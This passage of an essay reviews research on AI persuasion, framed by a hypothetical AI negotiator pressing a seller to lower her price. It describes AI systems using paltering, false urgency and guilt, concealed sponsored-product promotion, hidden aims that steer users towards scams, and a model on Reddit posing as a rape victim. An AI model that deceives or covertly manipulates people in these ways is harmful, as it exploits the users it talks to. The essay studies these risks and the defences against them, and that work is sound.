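Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people adopt whichever interpretation makes the data least surprising. The probability of exactly this record is 1.7 per cent if nothing changed and 8.3 per cent if the chance of success changed after the second company. The backer's story therefore fits about five times better, even if it is false. He does not have to lie, because he can truthfully say that a change is one possible reading of the record and that it fits about five times better than no change.

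He misleads her by choosing the turning point after seeing the results. If the investor considered all four places where a change could have happened and treated them as equally likely, she would find that the hypothesis of a change at some point fits only about 2.3 times better. But she would have to think of the other three herself, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people rely on experts to supply interpretations. They also assume that people do not discount an interpretation because its author is biased or devised it after seeing the data. In their view, the main results still hold when audiences are more sceptical.

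Persuaders still face a limit, because an interpretation that fits the data well tends to make the data unsurprising, and unsurprising data should not change anyone's mind very much. Suppose an investor believes that 20 per cent of funds are good, and that 75 per cent of good funds and 25 per cent of bad ones had high returns last year. He sees that one fund had high returns, so he gives it a 43 per cent chance of being good, but he won't invest below 50 per cent. If a broker claims that only good funds get high returns, she goes too far, because her story makes the fund's success more surprising than his own view does. She does better to say that all good funds and nearly a fifth of bad ones had high returns. This story fits as well as his own and raises his estimate to 57 per cent, so he invests.

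More data may not protect people, since a longer record gives a persuader more places to claim that something changed. Competition does not reliably favour the truth either. It pushes rival persuaders towards stories that fit the past too well, which tends to leave people's beliefs close to where they started. A persuader also does better with private messages adapted to each listener, as an AI could send to thousands of sellers. The buyer of the inspected machine at least broke even, but people who accept a bad interpretation can end up worse off on average than if nobody had tried to persuade them.

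### A persuader who can win on either side

Suppose a persuader convinces people 95 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that the claim is true, and if you started at 50 per cent you should stay there. Now suppose the persuader succeeds 95 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 60 per cent when it is false. The ratio is now about 1.6, so you should move from 50 per cent to only about 61 per cent, even if you feel certain. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the two rates differ, and they can be close even when the persuader is extremely good.

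The blogger Scott Alexander calls a method with such a gap an "asymmetric weapon". In Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), he wrote that logical debate is one because it is stronger in the hands of whoever is right. The passage quoted in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* adds that this holds in ideal conditions, which may never occur.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, come close to measuring the gap for AI. Their 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false. In the first of four studies, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered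 it by 12.1 when arguing against it.

On average, then, these people could infer almost nothing about who was right from having been persuaded. Very large changes in belief were better evidence. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of those who heard the case against a theory and 7 per cent of those who heard the case for one. If we treat the case against as the true side, that is a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, so a change that large would raise the probability that the AI was arguing for the truth from 50 to about 70 per cent. But nearly all the theories were false, so the difference may only reflect that the AI was better at creating doubt than belief.

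In another of the studies, researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. Part of the difference came from conversations in which the AI did not promote the theory as instructed and often argued against it instead. Requiring accuracy therefore gave the truth an advantage, which is encouraging because AI seems to persuade mainly by making many factual claims.

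The truth-only rule did not fully remove the effect. Costello and colleagues attribute what was left largely to paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, which fact-checkers find hard to catch because each claim is accurate. Conspiracy theories are also a favourable test for the rule, because little true evidence supports most of them. An AI limited to true statements could much more easily argue for either a high or a low valuation of a workshop.

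### Which defences still work

The buyer of the machine avoided a loss because she knew what the seller wanted, understood how he had produced the evidence, and could ignore a result that wasn't worth acting on. Some of these defences work better than others against a superhuman persuader.

Knowledge of the persuader's aim is the most robust of these. The owner knows that the AI wants a low price, and arguments about property need not make her forget it. But from this she can work out only which way to correct her estimate. To work out how far, she has to know how many facts the AI searched and how it chose among them. With a human negotiator, she can guess by imagining what she would have done in his place. She can't do this with a system that searches far more widely than she could and reads her much better. It may also predict how much she will discount its claims, and mention one expensive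 sale to make her discount them less.

The ability to refuse to update is the hardest to keep. A perfectly rational person would give an argument they can't answer no more weight than its likelihood ratio warrants. But most people who follow an argument and find no mistake come to believe its conclusion, and a far better reasoner can make sure they find none.

### Refusing to be moved by argument

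Alexander defends a cruder version of this ability in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox histories of the ancient world, and they seemed obviously correct. So did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not judge arguments in this field, and that if false arguments are as convincing as true ones, he should ignore how convincing they are and keep his original view. He still trusts his own reasoning on most other subjects.

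The workshop owner could adopt a similar policy towards the AI. However good its case seemed, she would change her minimum price only for reasons that someone else could check. She would still take the roof's condition into account, because a surveyor's report would be different if the roof were sound, but she would disregard the AI's overall case for £380,000.

The policy shuts out good arguments as well as bad ones. Suppose an AI offers her a series of deals, half of which would gain her £50,000 and half of which would lose her £50,000. If it convinces her to take 95 per cent of the good deals and 60 per cent of the bad ones, following its advice would earn her an average of £8,750 per offer, which she gives up by refusing them all. If it convinces her to take good and bad deals equally often, refusing costs her nothing on average. And if the rates are 95 and 60 per cent but a bad deal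 would lose her £100,000, following the advice would cost her an average of £6,250 per offer, so she is better off refusing.

Alexander thinks people who lack this defence are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but he accepts that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. The defence protects whatever someone happened to believe first, including her mistakes. If the owner had begun by wildly overestimating her workshop's value, the policy would help her keep overestimating it.

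She could defer to experts rather than trust her own first opinion. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends this as a first approximation but warns that persuaders can exploit it. He cites a newspaper article reporting that only 36 per cent of economists supported school vouchers, which strongly implied that most opposed them. Only 19 per cent opposed them, and the rest were unsure or had not answered. A persuader could mislead her with the same figure without lying.

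The post also suggests a less drastic policy for people who can't answer an argument. They can admit that the evidence looks overwhelming from the inside, notice that from the outside the situation looks like a typical case of being misled, and put off resolving the conflict. This suits bargaining rather well, because the owner does not have to control her beliefs. She can go home without signing even if she thinks the AI is probably right.

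How cautious she should be depends on how often the AI convinces people when it is wrong, which she can't discover by talking to it. A developer could measure this by having the system argue for claims known to be false and recording how many people it convinced.

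## How persuasive AI is, and whether it persuades by giving reasons

How wary the workshop owner should be of an argument she can't answer depends on how persuasive AI is and why. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk to an AI and compare their opinions before and after.

### AI against human experts

The toughest contest so far between AI and human persuaders comes from researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. In the first three, each target rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted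 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The AIs, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by providing information. The table gives results in points on the 100-point scale, relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
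| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI faced strong human competitors. The tournament had 1,154 entrants, and the canvassers had each held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each layperson and debater separately, none of them matched the AI's average. Among targets who initially opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

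Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the target, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could be chance. Within each experiment, the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

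The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and sent them in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Coaching the debaters had not eliminated the AI's lead, but when the researchers held some of the AIs to roughly the debaters' length and pace, those AIs' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

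In the fourth experiment, each target received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the targets again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same statements a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

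This decay is less comforting in a bargain than in politics. A voter who drifts back to her old opinion by election day votes as she would have anyway, but the workshop owner only has to be persuaded until she signs. If she then returns to her original valuation, she will regret a sale she can't undo. The decay strengthens the case for a right to withdraw, though how much a two-week withdrawal period would help depends on how much of the effect fades in that time.

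In text conversations with strangers about policy, these AIs come close to being superhuman persuaders, since they beat experts on all ten issues. But the definition requires success across many subjects, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the people they tested. The argument from control also assumes a persuader that can get whichever answer it wants, and the AIs fell well short of that, since more than half of the targets who started out opposed did not come to agree.

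### What makes a model persuasive

An earlier and larger study helps explain the AI's lead. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, across 707 political issues.

Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of their post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to pick the best of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A buyer who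 wanted a persuasive negotiator might therefore not need the most advanced system.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, and never more than one. This is some evidence against the view that AI persuades mainly by reading people, but the models had only targets' opinions, their stated reasons and details such as age and political party. Other information would be useful to an AI negotiator, such as how badly a seller needs the money. It could also use an accurate estimate of her minimum price to decide what to offer, without persuading her of anything.

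The researchers also gave the models different strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques that psychologists have recommended, such as recasting an argument in terms of the target's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

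Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. This is not very surprising for the method that picked among candidate replies, because it scored them only on how far they would shift opinion. That method is also an example of the indifference to reasons that Klenk describes.

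### Reasons or overload

In the 2026 experiments, an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and one limited to human length and speed made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 per cent.

Thirteen groups is a small sample, and the groups differed in other ways, but the targets' own ratings support the same conclusion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with targets' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Targets' feeling of having learned a lot was associated just as strongly with false claims as with true ones, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

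Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, so the workshop AI's forty claims in ten minutes are only a slight exaggeration. Targets could hardly have assessed each claim while also writing their replies.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways in which the number of claims might matter, but say their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight, as evidence should. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, and being moved by that argument isn't irrational. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which is a mistake when producing arguments takes the persuader almost no effort.

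The best evidence that people respond to reasons comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed features one at a time from an AI that argued people out of such beliefs. The full version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When told to persuade without evidence or argument, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling it to be brief halved its output and cut the number of claims it made by a third, yet belief fell by 13.8 points. In a second experiment, a single tailored message reduced belief by about 79 per cent as much as a whole conversation did.

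They conclude that people changed their minds because they received relevant counter-evidence, and that overload was not necessary. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness also changed their minds more, as one would expect if the evidence was what persuaded them.

This result is more consistent with the handicapped AI's than it might seem. Even the brief AI in Costello and colleagues' study made nearly 18 claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slow AI. Costello and colleagues also warn that they could have missed any loss smaller than about half of the full effect. And "facts" in their study covers several things, including sources and precise figures, any of which could make an unsound argument look solid.

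The AI in *Just the Facts* mostly argued for the truth. In the experiments where an AI argued both for and against conspiracy theories, it was about equally persuasive in either direction unless it had to be accurate. People rated the AI as more informative when it argued for a theory than when it argued against one, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could undo the damage, so these people were still responding to evidence but had treated bad evidence as good.

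Speed may itself make an AI more persuasive, since long, instant messages leave a target little time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues reason that if the AI had won by preventing careful thought, its effects should have faded faster than the humans', because opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. Instead, the AI kept 14 per cent of its effect and the humans kept 5 per cent, though with so little left of either, this is weak evidence. A more direct test would slow an AI down without shortening its messages. The handicap changed both speed and length, and the brief AI in *Just the Facts* still replied at full speed.

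People may also argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI debated everyday questions with people, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less than those who believed it was a person, apparently because they thought an AI could not change its mind, and it persuaded them more. The questions were trivial, but the same habit could hurt someone in a bargain. An owner who sees no point in disputing an AI's figures gives up her chance to get a better offer and does not work out her own objections to its case.

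The publicity test asks whether an influence would survive disclosure. In *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. But in an experiment on political issues reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing people the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions before they talked to it reduced persuasion on all 60 issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI had little effect. Some discount is rational, since a one-sided speaker selects which facts to present, but the result still suggests that part of the chatbot's usual influence depended on people not knowing its purpose.

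On balance, AI seems to persuade people through their reasoning, but its success does not depend on the reasons being good. The owner's sense of having heard a strong case is therefore little evidence that she has. The dispute about bypassing reason also seems largely irrelevant to present systems. Like the voters who believed that Jones was religious, the targets of these systems reason from what they hear, but the problems are what they hear and how little time they have to check it. Prior knowledge gives some protection. The AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among targets who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

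### Whether manipulative tactics work better

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested guilt and false urgency, the workshop AI's cruder tactics, in a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, or a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. A third of them read cards that argued for one side. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, which also had a side to argue for but did not disclose it.

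The model had one of two sets of instructions. The first told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. The second gave it the same kind of hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative tactic under the first set and 8.8 per cent did under the second.

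More manipulation did not consistently bring more success:

- On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, and there was no detectable difference between them.
- The model was most effective on investments. Both versions made people more likely than the cards did to reverse their preference between the funds, and to stake a small bonus on their choice. The manipulative version did better only at strengthening a view that people already leaned towards or were neutral about.
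- On supplements, the model was least effective. The manipulative version reversed more preferences than the cards or the other version. The version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less persuasion, while disparaging other people and sowing doubt about the target's surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal, since the model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

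The results are also harder to compare across topics than they seem. Akbulut and colleagues note that the cards about supplements, which they presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, so the model was compared with a stronger baseline. They also suggest that its success with investments may not be due to manipulation, since a conversation may help people understand technical details better than cards can.

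Results in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves to an action or give up money, even though their beliefs were less likely to strengthen. A persuader can evidently get people to act without strengthening their beliefs much. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' summary, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) similarly found that an AI's effects on attitudes can be unrelated to its effects on actions such as signing petitions, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. In their own donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore told the AI to stick to concrete facts about what a gift achieves.

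In a bargain, what matters is whether the other party signs. The DeepMind results suggest that an AI might keep much of its power to get a signature under a rule against guilt trips and false deadlines, because the version without manipulative instructions often did just as well. There would still be a reason for the rule, because a false deadline wrongs the owner even if the AI could have got the same price without it.

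### Outside the laboratory

If AI is this persuasive, one might expect to see the results everywhere. Several writers say that we don't.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading someone is easy compared with getting their attention. He cites an estimate that AI costs a campaign between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the expense of reaching people, against $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful but would not transform an election.

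In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. When one campaign had a chatbot text voters, 1.7 per cent replied, and only 10 to 20 per cent of those kept the conversation going for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand voters texted. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90 per cent of this spending, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races.

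The response rate is good evidence for Simon's point. The advertisements are much weaker evidence, because they aren't conversations and Republicans might have done even worse without them.

In the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, which shifted support for the policy by about 1 percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which shifted support by 21 points. Kalla concludes that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through a debate.

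In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) judges today's AI to be somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, holding a crowd's attention and founding new ideologies. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments in contrived settings, and objects that giving away part of a £1 bonus may be weak evidence about real donations.

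The same article also describes a contrary case involving ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. OpenAI had people rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran accounts with the model on the forum itself, where it reached the 98th percentile at changing real users' minds. It posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Linch thinks the Zurich experiment's lack of scruples makes it a better guide to how people would misuse AI than an ethical experiment can be.

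These findings can be reconciled. AI has had large effects on people who were already listening, such as paid participants and users of a forum devoted to argument, and small effects on people who had no reason to listen. A seller in a negotiation is listening because she has to hear the other side's offer and wants to know the reasons for it, so the other side already has the attention that campaigns struggle to get. The workshop owner's afternoon is much more like Kalla's one open conversation than the eight weeks of hints.

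Unlike Kalla's participants, who lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, she loses money if she lowers her price, and she knows that the AI is there to get her to lower it. The laboratory results could therefore overstate how much the AI would persuade her.

Kalla's weaker result is more relevant to the free valuation chatbot that has learned to talk down sellers' expectations. An occasional slanted remark would probably do little harm. But a seller who asks the chatbot what her building is worth has raised the subject herself and wants an answer, which gives it a much better opportunity to persuade her than Kalla's chatbot had.

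### Stakes, relationships and stronger systems

None of these studies shows how persuasive AI is when the stakes are high. Targets in the donation experiment were deciding what to do with £1, and the British participants in the DeepMind policy study with £3. The workshop owner stands to lose £80,000, which might lead her to check every claim and call a solicitor, or might make her easier to frighten. Akbulut and colleagues explain that researchers can't ethically cause people real harm in an experiment, so direct evidence about large losses may have to come from actual deals.

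Persuasion in long relationships is almost as poorly understood. Hackenburg and colleagues paired strangers, and Kalla's chatbot slipped in arguments about one policy over eight weeks, which is very different from being someone's trusted adviser. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) describes long-term studies in which people sought out an AI's company more and more while enjoying it less. People became most attached to systems that behaved as if they were moderately interested in a relationship. These studies show that people can become attached to an AI, but they don't measure how much money it could then persuade them to give up.

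The systems in these experiments are also already becoming outdated. Hackenburg and colleagues finished their four experiments in May 2026, and Linch notes that academic research lags well behind the models that companies release. The only forecast in these studies comes from the 2025 experiments, where the trend implied that a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the largest ones then available would be about 3.2 points more persuasive. That trend describes models that persuaded mostly by supplying a lot of information, and we can't tell from it whether a much stronger system would need 37 claims or could find the two or three that a particular seller couldn't resist.

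## Whether people notice and resist influence aimed at their biases

A seller who realises that an AI is exploiting her biases can discount what it says, ask for more time or walk away. The permissive view relies on this, because it makes people responsible for how they respond to charm and pressure. But in experiments, most people don't notice the influence, and noticing it helps them less than one might expect.

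### Dark patterns on websites

Designers were exploiting cognitive biases on websites long before there were capable chatbots. In 2010, the British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" for an interface that steers users into choices they would otherwise not make. According to *SusBench* (2025), he published the first catalogue of these designs as a "Hall of Shame". It included disguised advertisements and confirm-shaming, in which the option to refuse is worded to make people feel bad about choosing it.

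For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues used software to search about 11,000 shopping websites for dark patterns. They found 1,818 on 1,254 sites, about 11 per cent of those searched, according to the summary in *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022). *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) adds that 183 sites used deceptive designs and that 22 outside companies sold dark patterns ready-made. One would expect this trade if competition rewards firms for exploiting weaknesses.

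In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested whether dark patterns work by telling a large sample of Americans that they had been signed up for a paid identity-theft protection plan, and varying how hard it was to decline. According to Strahilevitz's 2022 presentation to the California Privacy Protection Agency, 11 per cent accepted when they had a plain choice between accepting and declining. Mild dark patterns, such as recommending acceptance and leaving out a simple "no", raised this to 26 per cent. Aggressive ones, which made people go through more screens and a confusing question to refuse, raised it to 42 per cent, or 37 per cent if everyone who abandoned the experiment is counted as refusing.

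The aggressive designs made people angry, but the mild ones more than doubled acceptances without doing so. A firm that wants to keep its customers therefore has good reason to prefer the mild ones. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild designs.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked best, while messages urging people to act now did not increase purchases. *SusBench* describes a later study by Koh and Seah, which found that false countdown timers and low-stock messages did increase purchases, especially among older consumers. The effect of a false deadline like the workshop AI's may therefore depend a good deal on who hears it and what is for sale.

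Strahilevitz and three colleagues have since tested whether people can protect themselves from dark patterns if they try. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, more than 1,700 people made six privacy choices while signing up for what looked like a real video streaming service. The researchers told half of them to always choose the most private option. Dark patterns, such as repeated prompts to reconsider, still got many of these people to give up more privacy than they otherwise would have. The designs affected rich and poor, young and old, and people at every level of education, so the earlier finding about education may not apply to dark patterns in general.

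A web page can't respond to a customer's doubts, and it usually shows everyone the same few tricks. Experiments with chatbots are closer to the owner's situation.

### A chatbot that recommends books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Sponsorship was therefore unrelated to quality, and people choosing without influence would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

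Some participants used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. The last column of the table shows the share of the books each person named that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

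| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at detecting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

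Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the small increase in the second row could be due to chance. The instruction to persuade had a large effect, which was similar for all five models.

The models seldom needed to make anything up. Outright fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. The models praised the sponsored books, linked them to what readers had said they liked, and described the alternatives briefly or with reservations. Conversations in which a model disparaged or neglected the alternatives were the most likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book. Because the models chose their own tactics, this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

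The finding still suggests another tactic that a truth-only rule would permit. The workshop AI could talk warmly about its own buyer and mention, accurately but without enthusiasm, that the owner could also try an estate agent, who would charge a fee and might take months. The owner would then know about her alternatives but have little reason to consider them.

### Noticing and resisting

When the chatbot was persuading openly, only 22.3 per cent of people reported any bias. But those who did notice identified the books it was promoting with an average accuracy of 80 per cent. Most people had not suspected anything, which is a different problem from being unable to work out what the chatbot was doing.

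Warning people about influence does not seem to be enough to make them resist it. Salvi and colleagues told one group in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products throughout. The detection rate doubled, but 55.5 per cent of the group still chose a sponsored book. That was 5.7 points lower than without the warning and labels. The difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows for a useful reduction of about 12 points. The comparison is less clean than one within a single experiment, because the researchers ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants.

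The sponsored books were no worse than the rest, so choosing one labelled as sponsored wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a group that had completely disregarded the chatbot's praise for these books would have chosen them about 20 per cent of the time. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people understood which books were sponsored but didn't connect this to what the chatbot was saying about them. That would fit the earlier experiment, in which showing people a political chatbot's aim and instructions reduced persuasion, while a label saying only that it was an AI barely did.

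In the concealed version, detection fell to 9.5 per cent, yet people still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as with the search engine. But the chatbot lost about half of its persuasive power, with the share of sponsored choices falling from about 41 percentage points above the 20 per cent expected by chance to about 21 points above it. To avoid notice, the models made fewer personal appeals, toned down their reservations about other books, and described those books more fully. Current systems apparently cannot hide their influence without losing some of it.

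This is awkward for accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence. On those accounts, the concealed chatbot would be the clearest case of manipulation, although it changed fewer choices and treated the alternatives more fairly than the open one. One could reply that how manipulative an influence is doesn't depend on how much it achieves. However, the more obvious persuader would probably cost the workshop owner more money.

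The trade-off may not last, because a more capable system might find arguments that are both inconspicuous and effective. That ability is part of what would make it a superhuman persuader.

### What debriefing shows

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a $1 bonus instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuading chatbot. It fell by 3.2 points in the neutral chatbot group and by 1.2 points in the search engine group, though the search engine group's drop could be chance.

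Defenders of the permissive view can cite this result. After people learned exactly how the chatbot had influenced them, most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it. They had also valued their books as highly as people who had faced no attempt at persuasion. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, since people who had merely given in would have taken the dollar. On this reading, the choices nearly passed an endorsement test.

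Critics can cite the same result as evidence of how thoroughly persuasion works. If a chatbot can give people a preference that they keep after learning where it came from, their continued approval may itself be an effect of the persuasion. The debriefing also left most of the chatbot's influence in place. People learned which books it had promoted, but they never got equally enthusiastic descriptions of the others.

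Both sides probably infer too much from the $1 choice. It tested whether people thought their book was worth more than a dollar, when the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. A reader could resent being steered away from a novel she would have preferred and still keep the book. A better test would have let everyone choose again from the same catalogue with neutral descriptions.

The 5-point fall was also more substantial than it sounds. Only about 35 per cent of people had kept a book in the first place, so the net fall is equivalent to one in seven of them giving it up. That average includes people who had chosen unsponsored books and had less reason to reconsider. If everyone who changed their mind had chosen a sponsored book, and people kept sponsored and unsponsored books at the same rate, roughly a quarter of those who had kept a sponsored book would have given it up after talking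 to the openly persuasive chatbot. The experiment doesn't show how many really did, but it may be misleading to say that few of the people with most reason to change their minds did so.

A similar debriefing would be more informative in the workshop case. The owner could say whether she would accept £380,000 again, and the alternative would be keeping her building rather than getting a dollar. She might also be less forgiving than a reader, since being steered towards a different novel does a reader little harm.

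### Assistants with a hidden aim

The workshop owner at least knows whose interests the AI serves, while people who ask an assistant for advice usually assume that it serves theirs.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary problems to discuss with GPT-4o. Some chose a purchase, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, and others decided how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a probable scam, an over-budget product, and one with a low initial price and continuing fees. Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with the assistant, and rated them again.

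One version of the assistant tried to help. Another had a hidden aim of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. In the financial cases, people switched to a harmful option 61.4 per cent of the time with the hidden aim alone, 59.6 per cent with the tactics added, and 28.3 per cent with the helpful assistant. The paper's abstract instead gives 62.3 per cent for the hidden aim and 35.8 per cent for the helpful assistant, but the difference is large on either set of figures. In the emotional cases, the rates were 42.3, 41.5 and 12.8 per cent, in the same order.

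The list of tactics therefore added little. Akbulut and colleagues' larger study also found that instructions to manipulate did not consistently increase success. In these experiments, most of the harm came from the assistant's hidden aim, which a ban on particular tactics would leave in place.

Most people who talked to the assistants with hidden aims found them helpful. Among those who discussed purchases with the version that had no list of tactics, 86.8 per cent found it helpful and 13.2 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. When the assistant had the list, 28.9 per cent mentioned such signs, so the tactics seem to have made the influence easier to notice without making it more effective. In the emotional cases, fewer than one in ten people in either group mentioned a motive. The researchers didn't ask directly about doubts, so these figures may understate how many people had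 them.

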